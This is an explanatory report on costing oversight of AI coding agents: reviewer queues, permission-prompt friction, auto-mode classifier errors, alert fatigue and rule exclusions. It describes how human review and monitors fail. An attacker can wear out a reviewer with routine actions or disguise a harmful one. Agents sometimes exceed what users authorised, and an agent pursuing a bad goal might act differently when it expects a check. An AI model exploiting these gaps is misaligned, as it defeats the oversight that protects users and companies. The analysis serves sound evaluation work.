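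Over 100 alerts, the total waiting time rises from about 4 hours to 111. Two of the alerts are hits, so the added waiting is about 54 hours per hit, compared with 5 hours of labour. If every waiting alert held up an engineer whose time costs $120 an hour, the added waiting would cost about $6,400 per hit and the labour $600. If the agents could do other useful work while they waited, the delay might cost very little.

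The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the time spent on one alert is independent of the time spent on the next. It also assumes that the reviewer is always on duty, takes alerts in order and finishes each before starting another. The load must be below 100%, or the queue will keep growing. Real alerts often come in bursts, for example when one attack triggers several, and this usually makes waits longer. Waits also vary widely around the mean. In this example, 47% of alerts arrive when the reviewer is free and do not wait at all.

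Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the same formula to people who review AI-generated work. In their example, a task takes a person an hour without AI and 51 minutes on average with it, but a few of the AI-assisted tasks need lengthy corrections later. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it.

They also show how delay can lead to misses. Time spent checking one draft holds up all the others, so a reviewer who takes this delay into account will check fewer drafts when the queue is long. In another of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, so the reviewer raises the threshold for checking a draft from an 11% chance of error to 33%.

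A separate queue for investigations reduces delay considerably. Suppose the reviewer spends 10 minutes on every alert and passes each hit to a second person, who spends the remaining 4 hours and 50 minutes on it. New alerts then wait 2.5 minutes on average, and hits wait about 35 minutes more for the investigator. Some of this improvement comes simply from adding a second person.

With only one person, the result depends on whether new alerts can interrupt an investigation, a distinction explained in KTH's *EP2200 Queueing theory and teletraffic systems*. If the reviewer puts new alerts ahead of waiting investigations but always finishes the one in progress, the mean wait for a new alert is still about 45 minutes. If the reviewer pauses the investigation whenever an alert arrives, Virtamo's formula in *Priority queues* gives a mean wait of 2.5 minutes, the same as with two people. The investigation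 then takes about 7 hours and 15 minutes from start to finish, because the reviewer spends a third of that time on new alerts. This calculation assumes the reviewer loses no time switching between cases. The longer investigation also matters if an attacker can do more damage before it ends.

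## Measuring friction for users

Friction is the attention an oversight scheme requires from the AI system's user, along with the interruptions and lost output it causes them. When the user is also the reviewer, like the engineer in the database example, an evaluator should count the minutes spent on a request only once, as either labour or friction. Friction also includes losses that aren't recorded as review time, such as the time the engineer needs to get back into the interrupted work.

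### What an approval prompt costs

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files without asking but needs the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. No monitor flags suspicious actions first, so the user does the checking, and approving a harmless command counts as a correct pass. In the database example, the harmless command counted as a false alarm because a monitor had already flagged it. The user has to read the request in both cases.

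Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how long people take to approve an AI agent's actions. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142.1 seconds, or 7.9 seconds per prompt.

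The table below applies that time to 100,000 prompts, of which 1 in 1,000 concerns a harmful action. It assumes that users reject 3% of all prompts, as Anthropic reported for Claude Code in August 2026, and stop 13.6% of the harmful actions, as testers did in an experiment described below.

| Outcome | User's answer | Prompts | Users' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Rejects a harmful action | 14 | 2 minutes |
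| Miss | Approves a harmful action | 86 | 11 minutes |
| False alarm | Rejects a harmless action | 2,986 | 6.5 hours |
| Correct pass | Approves a harmless action | 96,914 | 212.5 hours |

All four outcomes cause some friction, but nearly all of it comes from correct passes. At $120 an hour for users' time, the prompts cost about $26,300, and an evaluation that priced correct passes at zero would miss 97% of that. Like other running costs, reading time matters only for deciding whether to prompt users at all.

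Rejecting a harmless action can also save the user trouble. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task, while only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. If a rejection spares the user an hour of undoing unwanted edits, the evaluator should subtract that hour from the cost of the false alarm.

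### Why a retry costs less than a lost session

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with the classifier described earlier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 "overeager" ones, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. A wrong block usually leads to one retry.

The same error rate would disrupt users much more if every block ended the session. Suppose the classifier checks 200 harmless actions in a session. If false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%, so more than half of such sessions would end before the work was finished. With retries, the average session has 0.8 false alarms and the agent continues working.

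Repeated false alarms can still end a session when Claude Code runs without a user interface, because nobody is there to take over. False alarms can also cluster. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier at first treats only the project folder and its linked online repositories as trusted. It blocks uploads to a company's other repositories and storage until someone adds them to a list, so an agent that needs one of these may be blocked repeatedly. Writing the list prevents this but takes time, which the evaluator should divide among all the sessions that benefit.

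Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to overwrite its history. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they cannot show what share of such actions users would catch by themselves.

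A count of blocks does not show how many were correct. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if each session had about 26 checked actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce a block in about 10% of sessions even if no agent attempted anything harmful. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to learn whether the blocks were useful.

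### How well users read prompts

Anthropic suggests that the 97% approval rate means many users are approving prompts by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for this, because even a careful user would approve nearly everything if harmful commands were rare. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does.

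A controlled experiment provides better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and changed one permission prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
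|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| **Total** | **143 (13.6%)** | **910 (86.4%)** | **1,053** |

If the testers had also reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the combined scheme would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than auto mode stopped alone. Users would also have had to answer a prompt for every harmless command.

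The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each prompt may therefore make the user less likely to notice the next dangerous command, in addition to taking up time.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something. Developers protecting their own work might do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that auto mode would probably still perform better, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use. The published results also cover only dangerous commands, so they do not show how often the testers rejected harmless ones.

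Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions.

Developers' own accounts are more favourable than the experiment's results. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

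In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% did. Warning people about the risks may not help much. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

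### How users get rid of prompts

Many users stop the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

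An evaluator who counted only prompts would see friction falling. But a user who never sees a prompt cannot stop a harmful action, so misses become more common. If three-quarters of sessions still had prompts, and users caught 13.6% of the harmful actions in those sessions, they would catch about 10% overall. Broad allow-rules would lower that rate further.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Prompts that did not make the effect of a command clear contributed to the damage in 31 reports. Approving a request to run a setup script, for example, authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports show what can happen when prompts are too frequent or too vague, but not how often automatic approval goes wrong, because they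 cover only cases where damage occurred.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that using one reduced permission prompts by 84% inside the company. A broad allow-rule might reduce them just as much, but it would be less safe because it would let the agent delete anything the user can delete. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules while it is on, because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

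### How much effort users will tolerate

Users were avoiding security checks long before AI agents existed. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies, and found that they weighed the costs and benefits they experienced or expected. The compliance budget is the limited effort people have for following such rules. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this research, adds that perceived effort matters more than effort an outsider can measure, and that it accumulates across tasks. A new prompt may therefore use up effort that the user would have put into an existing check, and an evaluation of the new prompt alone would miss this effect.

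*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that users who ignore security advice often act rationally. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under a second a day. If the advice takes longer than that to follow, users lose more time to it than they would to the attack, even if it prevents every case. In general, advice is worth following only if the burden of following it is less than the harm from an attack multiplied by the reduction in the attack's probability.

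The same condition can show when a permission prompt is worth reading:

cost of reading < base rate × share of harmful actions the user stops × saving per hit

At $120 an hour, the 7.9 seconds a user spends reading a prompt cost about 26 cents. Stopping a harmful action saves $9,800 in the database example. If users stop 13.6% of harmful actions, prompts are worthwhile only when more than about 1 in 5,000 actions is harmful. If users stop only 5%, as the testers did late in a session, more than about 1 in 1,900 actions must be harmful. These figures combine timings from one group of people, detection rates from another and invented prices, so an organisation would need to substitute its own data.

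The condition can undervalue a check that deters attacks, because such a check can be useful without producing any hits. Herley found no evidence that browser warnings about invalid website certificates had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all of them were false positives. But Herley noted that attackers avoided using certificates to avoid triggering the warnings. Most harmful actions by coding agents are probably mistakes, which a check is less likely to deter, but an agent that deliberately pursued a bad goal might behave differently if it expected a check.

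Herley's argument also depends on who bears the loss. Banks usually refunded customers who lost money to fraud, so customers had little reason to spend time preventing it. Similarly, a developer spends time answering the prompts, but the company and its customers bear the loss when orders are deleted. The developer could therefore reasonably turn off prompts that are worthwhile for the company. The evaluator should add up the costs to everyone, and not treat a user's decision to disable a check as proof that the check isn't worthwhile.

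Users accept more friction when they think a mistake would do serious harm. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both choices resemble lowering the intervention threshold for actions where a miss would do more harm.

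Letting users write all the rules in advance may not work as well. In one version of Yan's experiment, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved 67% of the prompts for actions outside the assigned task, compared with 40% among participants who were asked about every action. The participants who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but also blocked fewer unwanted actions. The experiment could not establish why, partly because the rules determined which prompts each participant saw.

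### What higher output can and cannot show

Removing prompts should let users finish more work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Vorwerck reports that across all Claude Code use, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Neither figure isolates the effect of removing prompts. Developers who adopt auto mode may already have been more productive, or may have chosen it for long projects that produce many pull requests. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality. A better test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and compare how much usable work each produces, after accounting for the time people spend fixing mistakes.

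Supervising agents can be demanding even when they increase output. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half reported both. The evaluator should compare the new scheme with the old one, because comparing it with working without an agent would mix the agent's benefits with the effort of overseeing it.

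### Measures an evaluator can collect

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per task | Each request for the user's approval | It falls when users turn off the check |
| Seconds per prompt | Time the user spends reading and answering | A prompt left open over lunch causes delay but takes little attention |
| Abandoned tasks | Tasks the user gives up after a prompt or block, compared with similar tasks without one | Users also give up because the agent is doing badly |
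| Disabled checks | New allow-rules, switches to a less restrictive mode and the prompt that came just before | A switch to a sandbox may be safe |
| Appeals | Blocks that the user overrides or asks the agent to retry | Users may give up without appealing, or appeal against a correct block |

The evaluator needs both the number of prompts and the time they take, because the number alone can overstate the time saved. In Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer reduced the average number of prompts by 44%, from 18 to 10. The time spent on them fell by only 16%, from 142.1 to 120.0 seconds, because each remaining prompt took 12 seconds instead of 7.9. The reviewer had approved many of the routine actions and left the more questionable ones to the user.

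Claude Code already records some of this friction. It lists recently blocked actions, lets the user mark one for a retry, and can send details of each block to a company's own logging program. The list leaves out actions that the system blocked because the classifier failed to return a verdict, though these also interrupt work. In manual mode, prompts for shell commands can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. Logging that choice would show which prompt led the user to switch.

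To split these measures by outcome, someone who knows the project should label a random sample of actions as harmful or harmless, without seeing what the user decided. The sample should include actions that ran without a prompt. Because harmful actions are rare, the evaluator may also need to insert test prompts like those in Anthropic's experiment, and should count the time users spend on them as part of the time the evaluation takes.

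Without these labels, a block that protects the user looks the same as one that gets in the way. In Yan's experiment, the "never" rules blocked 42 actions without showing a prompt. Of these, 31 went beyond the assigned task, but the user needed the assistant to complete the other 11.

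## Accounting for alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention or response that follows exposure to many alerts. Extra alerts do more than add reading time, because a tired reviewer may approve harmful actions that a fresh one would have stopped. A scheme that raises more alerts can therefore turn some of its hits into misses, so an evaluator can't count the outcomes at one alert volume and reuse the counts at another.

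The numbers in this example are invented. Ten harmful actions occur, and a reviewer checks everything the monitor flags.

| | Narrow monitor | Broad monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 9 | 9.9 |
| Share of these the reviewer recognises | 80% | 60% |
| **Harmful actions stopped** | **7.2** | **5.9** |

The broad monitor flags more harmful actions than the narrow one, but the scheme that uses it stops fewer. With the costs from the database example ($10,000 for a miss, $200 for a hit and $10 for a false alarm), the narrow monitor costs about $30,400 and the broad one $43,700. An evaluator who assumed 80% recognition for both would estimate the broad monitor's cost at $24,300 and choose it.

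A fixed charge per alert would not solve the problem, because the cost of an extra alert depends on the queue. In this queue, the fall in recognition loses about two hits, each worth $9,800, so the 100 extra alerts cost about $194 each on top of the $10 for reading them. With twice as many harmful actions, the $194 would double, and if the reviewer had time to spare, it might be zero.

Fatigue also raises the probability of harm at which an alert is worth sending. If recognition stayed at 80%, the 100 extra alerts would be worth sending as long as at least 0.13% of them were harmful. If recognition falls to 60%, that threshold rises to about 3.2%. More than three of the extra alerts would then have to be harmful, but the narrow monitor missed only one harmful action.

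### When more of the alarms are false

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how far recognition falls by varying the share of alarms that were false while keeping the total number constant. They analysed results from 51 participants, recruited at a university, who played junior security analysts. Each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Participants had a guide to help them decide, but nobody told them how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

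| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alarms | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Median share of true alarms caught | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Median precision (share of escalated alarms that were true) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Mean share of alarms judged correctly | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Mean time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, and the difference in the share of true alarms caught was not.

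The mix of alarms, rather than worse judgement, explains nearly all of the drop in precision. The medians for the 50% group imply that a typical participant wrongly escalated about 21% of false alarms. Someone with the same skill who faced 7 true alarms and 43 false ones would make 5.8 correct escalations and 8.9 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.39. The 86% group had a median precision of 0.33 and a mean of 0.42.

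The extra time per alarm is harder to interpret. People may check more carefully when most alarms are false, in which case the time spent on each alarm depends on how many others are false. Or false alarms may take longer to judge in this task. For that to explain the whole difference, a false alarm would have to take about 24 seconds and a true one about 8. Layman and Roden did not compare the two.

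The experiment is weak evidence about fatigue over a working day. Sessions lasted about an hour, and participants sped up as they went on, from either practice or tiredness. Each person in the 86% group saw only seven true alarms, and the group's mean detection rate was lower (0.69 against 0.78), so a real decline could have gone undetected.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found that rarity makes people more likely to miss attacks. Their participants each handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Everyone handled the same number of emails, so a larger workload can't explain the result.

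The two findings are compatible. One alarm in seven was real even in Layman and Roden's group with 86% false alarms, whereas as few as one email in 100 was an attack in Sawyer and Hancock's study. Sawyer and Hancock call their result a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at spotting the rest. Similarly, a reviewer who recognises 80% of harmful AI actions in a test where half the actions are harmful may recognise far fewer in real use, if harmful actions are rarer there. Multiplying the monitor's detection rate by 80% would then overstate the hit rate.

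Volume may have a separate effect. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) ran three experiments on how well people detect phishing emails. They found that making phishing rare could reduce people's ability to recognise it, and that a heavier email load could reduce accuracy even when half the messages were phishing. But participants detected phishing at close to chance level throughout, so the effects may differ in size for trained reviewers.

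### Repeated alerts and workload in clinics

Hospitals and clinics have much longer records of how people respond to alerts. Their software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and reminds them about care such as vaccinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years.

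Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

If the first relationship is causal, an extra reminder can reduce the total number that a clinician accepts. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted about 20%, or 0.64 per visit. With 4.2 reminders and an acceptance rate 30% lower, the clinician would accept 14%, or 0.59 per visit. This is the same pattern as in the invented example, but much weaker.

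However, the causation may partly run the other way. If a doctor dismisses a vaccination reminder and the patient stays unvaccinated, the software may show it again at the next visit. A clinician who accepts few reminders would then receive more of them, and more repeats, even without being fatigued. Volume alone also doesn't explain why, in the same data, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this reflects some unmeasured difference between patients.

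Total workload, measured by patients or visits per year, had no detectable effect on how often clinicians accepted alerts. But annual totals partly measure how many days someone works, and the study had no data on time pressure, so this doesn't rule out that clinicians respond differently to alerts when they are rushed.

Clinicians also did not clearly become numb to a particular alert over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. Many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. A later study, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66%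 of these warnings each year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Repeated, uninformative alerts are therefore a more likely cause of the decline in clinicians' acceptance of alerts than the number of patients or the age of an alert. But the evidence is mostly observational, and acceptance is an imperfect measure of attention.

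### Why an override is not always an error

Clinicians often have good reason to override an alert, that is, to dismiss it and carry on. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

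Alerts with similar override rates can lead to very different amounts of harm. In one of the studies, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. Experts considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones. That is about 6 inappropriate overrides per 100 allergy alerts and 69 per 100 kidney alerts.

Clinicians may also override an alert and still respond sensibly. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. If an evaluator counted all 742 overrides as misses, the count would mostly consist of cases where clinicians intended to follow up, although the recorded reasons don't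 prove that they did.

The override rate can fall even when nobody's attention has changed. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug-interaction alerts before the hospital retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Suppose the hospital had removed half its alerts, and pharmacists had always overridden the ones it removed. Every 100 alerts with 93 overrides would become 50 alerts with 43 overrides, which is 86%.

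Low reported fatigue can also be a bad sign. One participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said there was no fatigue because the alerts were ineffective and staff did not rely on them.

To include fatigue in a cost table, an evaluator needs to know how often reviewers wrongly dismiss harmful cases at different alert volumes. Few clinical studies measure this, but one that Ancker and colleagues cite comes closer than any override rate does. Experts reviewed decisions about the blood thinner warfarin, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time.

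### Whether correct alerts add to fatigue

If fatigue comes from the effort of judging alerts, correct alerts should add to it, perhaps more than false ones because they often take longer to investigate. The cost of a hit would then include some fatigue. If fatigue instead comes from learning that alerts are usually wrong, correct alerts should counteract it, which would slightly lower the cost of a hit.

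Some evidence supports the benefit. In experiments that Layman and Roden cite, people told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to it at roughly those rates. In another experiment, participants trained on alarms of which 52% were real later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than those trained on alarms of which 12% were real. Seeing real alarms apparently taught them what to look for.

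A correct alert can still be a burden if it calls for no action. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review that covers 48 studies of alerting, reports that large numbers of "false or non-actionable" alerts overwhelmed staff, some of whom began to ignore alarms. Because the review groups false alerts with non-actionable ones, it is impossible to tell how much correct alerts contributed to the problem.

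None of these studies isolates the effect of a correct, useful alert. Layman and Roden kept the total number of alarms at 50, so every additional true alarm replaced a false one. A direct test would keep the number of false alarms constant and add true ones. Until someone runs that test, an evaluator can calculate the total cost twice, first assuming that fatigue depends on all alerts and then assuming that it depends only on false ones. The two results will be close if nearly all alerts are false, but they could differ a great deal in a setting like Tsegai and colleagues' test of security agents, where nearly all the investigations concerned real attacks.

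### Simulated guards that limit the reviewer's load

Turan proposes that a guard for AI agents should take the reviewer's fatigue into account when it decides what to escalate. The finding described earlier, that escalating almost everything had the lowest cost, assumed a reviewer who never tires. Turan then simulated one who does. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer recognises a dangerous action with probability:

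*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue begins. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's recognition rate is 100% for the first 25 reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

The simulation used the same 125 difficult actions as before. "Dangerous" here includes actions that merely needed approval.

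| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, the guard stops more dangerous actions by sending fewer actions to the reviewer. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The percentages also depend on the test set, in which two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous.

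Fatigue could also help an attacker. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many routine ones to wear out a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated only 26%, the attack began to succeed at about 100 routine actions, and by about 250 its chance of success had reached 80%, the same ceiling as at the higher escalation rate. These figures assume that the malicious action reaches the reviewer. Escalating fewer actions means using a higher cutoff, so an attacker might instead try to make the action look safe enough to skip review.

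Real reviewers probably don't follow this curve. They make mistakes when fresh and recover after a break, and the formula omits both. In the permission-prompt experiment described earlier, testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which matches the direction of Turan's assumption, but even at the start they missed most of the dangerous commands.

An operator could measure how reviewers' recognition of harmful cases changes with alert volume instead of assuming a curve. Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in decision quality as a reviewer's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy at a later time, but the evidence they cite for this decline in security teams is analysts' own impressions. A better study would randomly assign reviewers to different alert volumes, plant known harmful cases throughout the shift, and record how many each reviewer recognised.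 Even a rough curve would show whether doubling the number of alerts lowers recognition by two percentage points or twenty.

Ranking alerts is another way to limit the load, because reviewers can start with the most suspicious and stop when their time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested rules that rank a security alert higher if, for example, its type is rare or several different alerts affect the same computer. Across eight datasets, the combined rules ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one about 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by the alerts' own severity labels. No analysts took part, so any relief from fatigue is inferred from the better ranking. Uetz and colleagues also assume that every alert takes the same time to judge, so their results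 can't show how many hours of work the ranking saves.

### Exclusions that outlast the noise

A team can also reduce its load by excluding certain events from a noisy rule. For example, one security rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer. Upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus program also set it off, so a maintainer added an exclusion for actions by the computer's own account. Teams usually handle benign triggers this way, and each exclusion may be reasonable.

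In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) measured what happens to such exclusions over time, using 8,234 changes made over nine years to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 changes and removed them in 304. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

Maintainers did not seem to pay more attention to the exclusions that mattered most. Exclusions affecting the only rule in the collection for detecting a particular attack technique lasted about as long as the rest. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions survive because they remove the alerts that would have prompted someone to reconsider them. That explanation fits the data, but they did not test it.

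The researchers measured these effects, but the study has limits. One of the researchers checked cases by hand, and the software that identified the exclusions was right in 48 of the 58 that the researcher could decide. The rules come from a shared collection, so the study doesn't show how individual companies change their own copies. It also doesn't measure fatigue. But where the researchers could match descriptions to changes that added exclusions, maintainers mentioned false positives or similar problems in 31% of those changes, compared with 3% of unrelated changes.

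An exclusion turns false alarms into correct passes, which immediately lowers the cost of review. It also turns any hit that matches it into a miss, and because a miss raises no alert, the team may never trace the miss to the exclusion. Suppose an exclusion removes 500 false alarms a year at $10 each, saving $5,000 a year. If each lost hit costs $9,800, the exclusion is worthwhile only if it hides fewer than about one harmful action every two years. If the company stops using the noisy program after a year, the saving ends, but the exclusion can still hide harmful actions until someone removes it.

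The risk also depends on whether an attacker can exploit the exclusion. Dhananjeyan and U found that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of file-path exclusions just by choosing a suitable filename, though they observed no attacks that did so. They recommend giving exclusions an expiry or review date, starting with the 12% of file-path exclusions that are both broad and easy to satisfy. In one change they examined, a maintainer had replaced bare filenames such as "chrome.exe" with full file paths, so that a malicious program could no longer avoid an alert just by having the right name.

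## Setting uncertain costs and reporting the result

An organisation can time its reviewers, but it may have no record of what a missed harmful action costs, and the worst kind of miss may never have happened. An evaluator can still use a range for each uncertain cost, check which ranges affect the decision, and publish enough detail for readers to substitute their own figures.

### The procedure in order

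1. Choose one unit and one period, and use them for every scheme. The period should be long enough to include the repairs that follow a miss.
2. Define an action and a harmful action before looking at any results. Decide how to treat benign triggers and attempts that would have failed anyway.
3. Enter a low, a central and a high value for each of the four costs. A zero needs a reason, like any other value.
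4. Use the base rate of harmful actions in deployment, not in the test set.
5. Calculate the cost of never intervening.
6. Report the number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes beside the total cost.

For the first step, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), which is about measuring the time AI saves, recommends reporting computing bills in money and labour in minutes, in separate columns. The exchange rate between the two depends on the organisation, so readers can apply their own.

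Evaluators need to vary the costs within the third step's ranges together as well as one at a time. Scheme B, for example, checks a million actions, 1,000 of them harmful, and costs 4,265 staff-hours, compared with 6,000 for no oversight. If each hit took 2 hours instead of half an hour, B's total would be 5,465 hours. If each false alarm took 20 minutes instead of 10, the total would be 5,930. Either change alone leaves B's total below 6,000, but the two together would raise it to 7,130, making B worse than no oversight.

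The base rate can matter just as much. With 500 harmful actions instead of 1,000, B would cost about 3,470 hours, while no oversight would cost only 3,000.

Lijo tested how a wrong base rate affects a reviewer. An AI model checked financial briefs drafted by another model, and 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure that Lijo had inserted. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer checked all 40 drafts and let no errors through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. The prompt counted each check as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Per draft, the false rate therefore saved 21 minutes of checking but added 135 minutes for missed errors. The experiment used one reviewer model with the costs written into its prompt, so it is not evidence about people.

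Always intervening is another simple policy worth including in the comparison, alongside never intervening. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares medical tests with both. It cites a model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy. The model underestimated the risk of cancer, so using it was worse than performing a biopsy on every man at elevated risk. For an AI agent, always intervening means asking a person to approve every action. In the example, this would take 166,500 hours for the harmless actions alone, but it may be reasonable for an agent that takes only a few high-stakes actions a day.

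### When nobody knows the cost of a miss

Break-even analysis lets an evaluator make a decision without choosing a value for an unknown cost. The evaluator calculates the value at which the decision changes, then judges only whether the true cost is above or below it.

Excluding the cost of misses, B takes 3,065 staff-hours and prevents 800 misses, so it has a lower total cost than no oversight if a miss costs more than 3,065/800, or about 3.8 hours. A takes 7,165 hours, 4,100 more than B, and prevents another 100 misses. It has a lower total cost than B only if a miss costs more than 4,100/100, or 41 hours.

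| Cost of a miss, in staff-hours | No oversight | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **2,000** | 7,365 | 3,465 |
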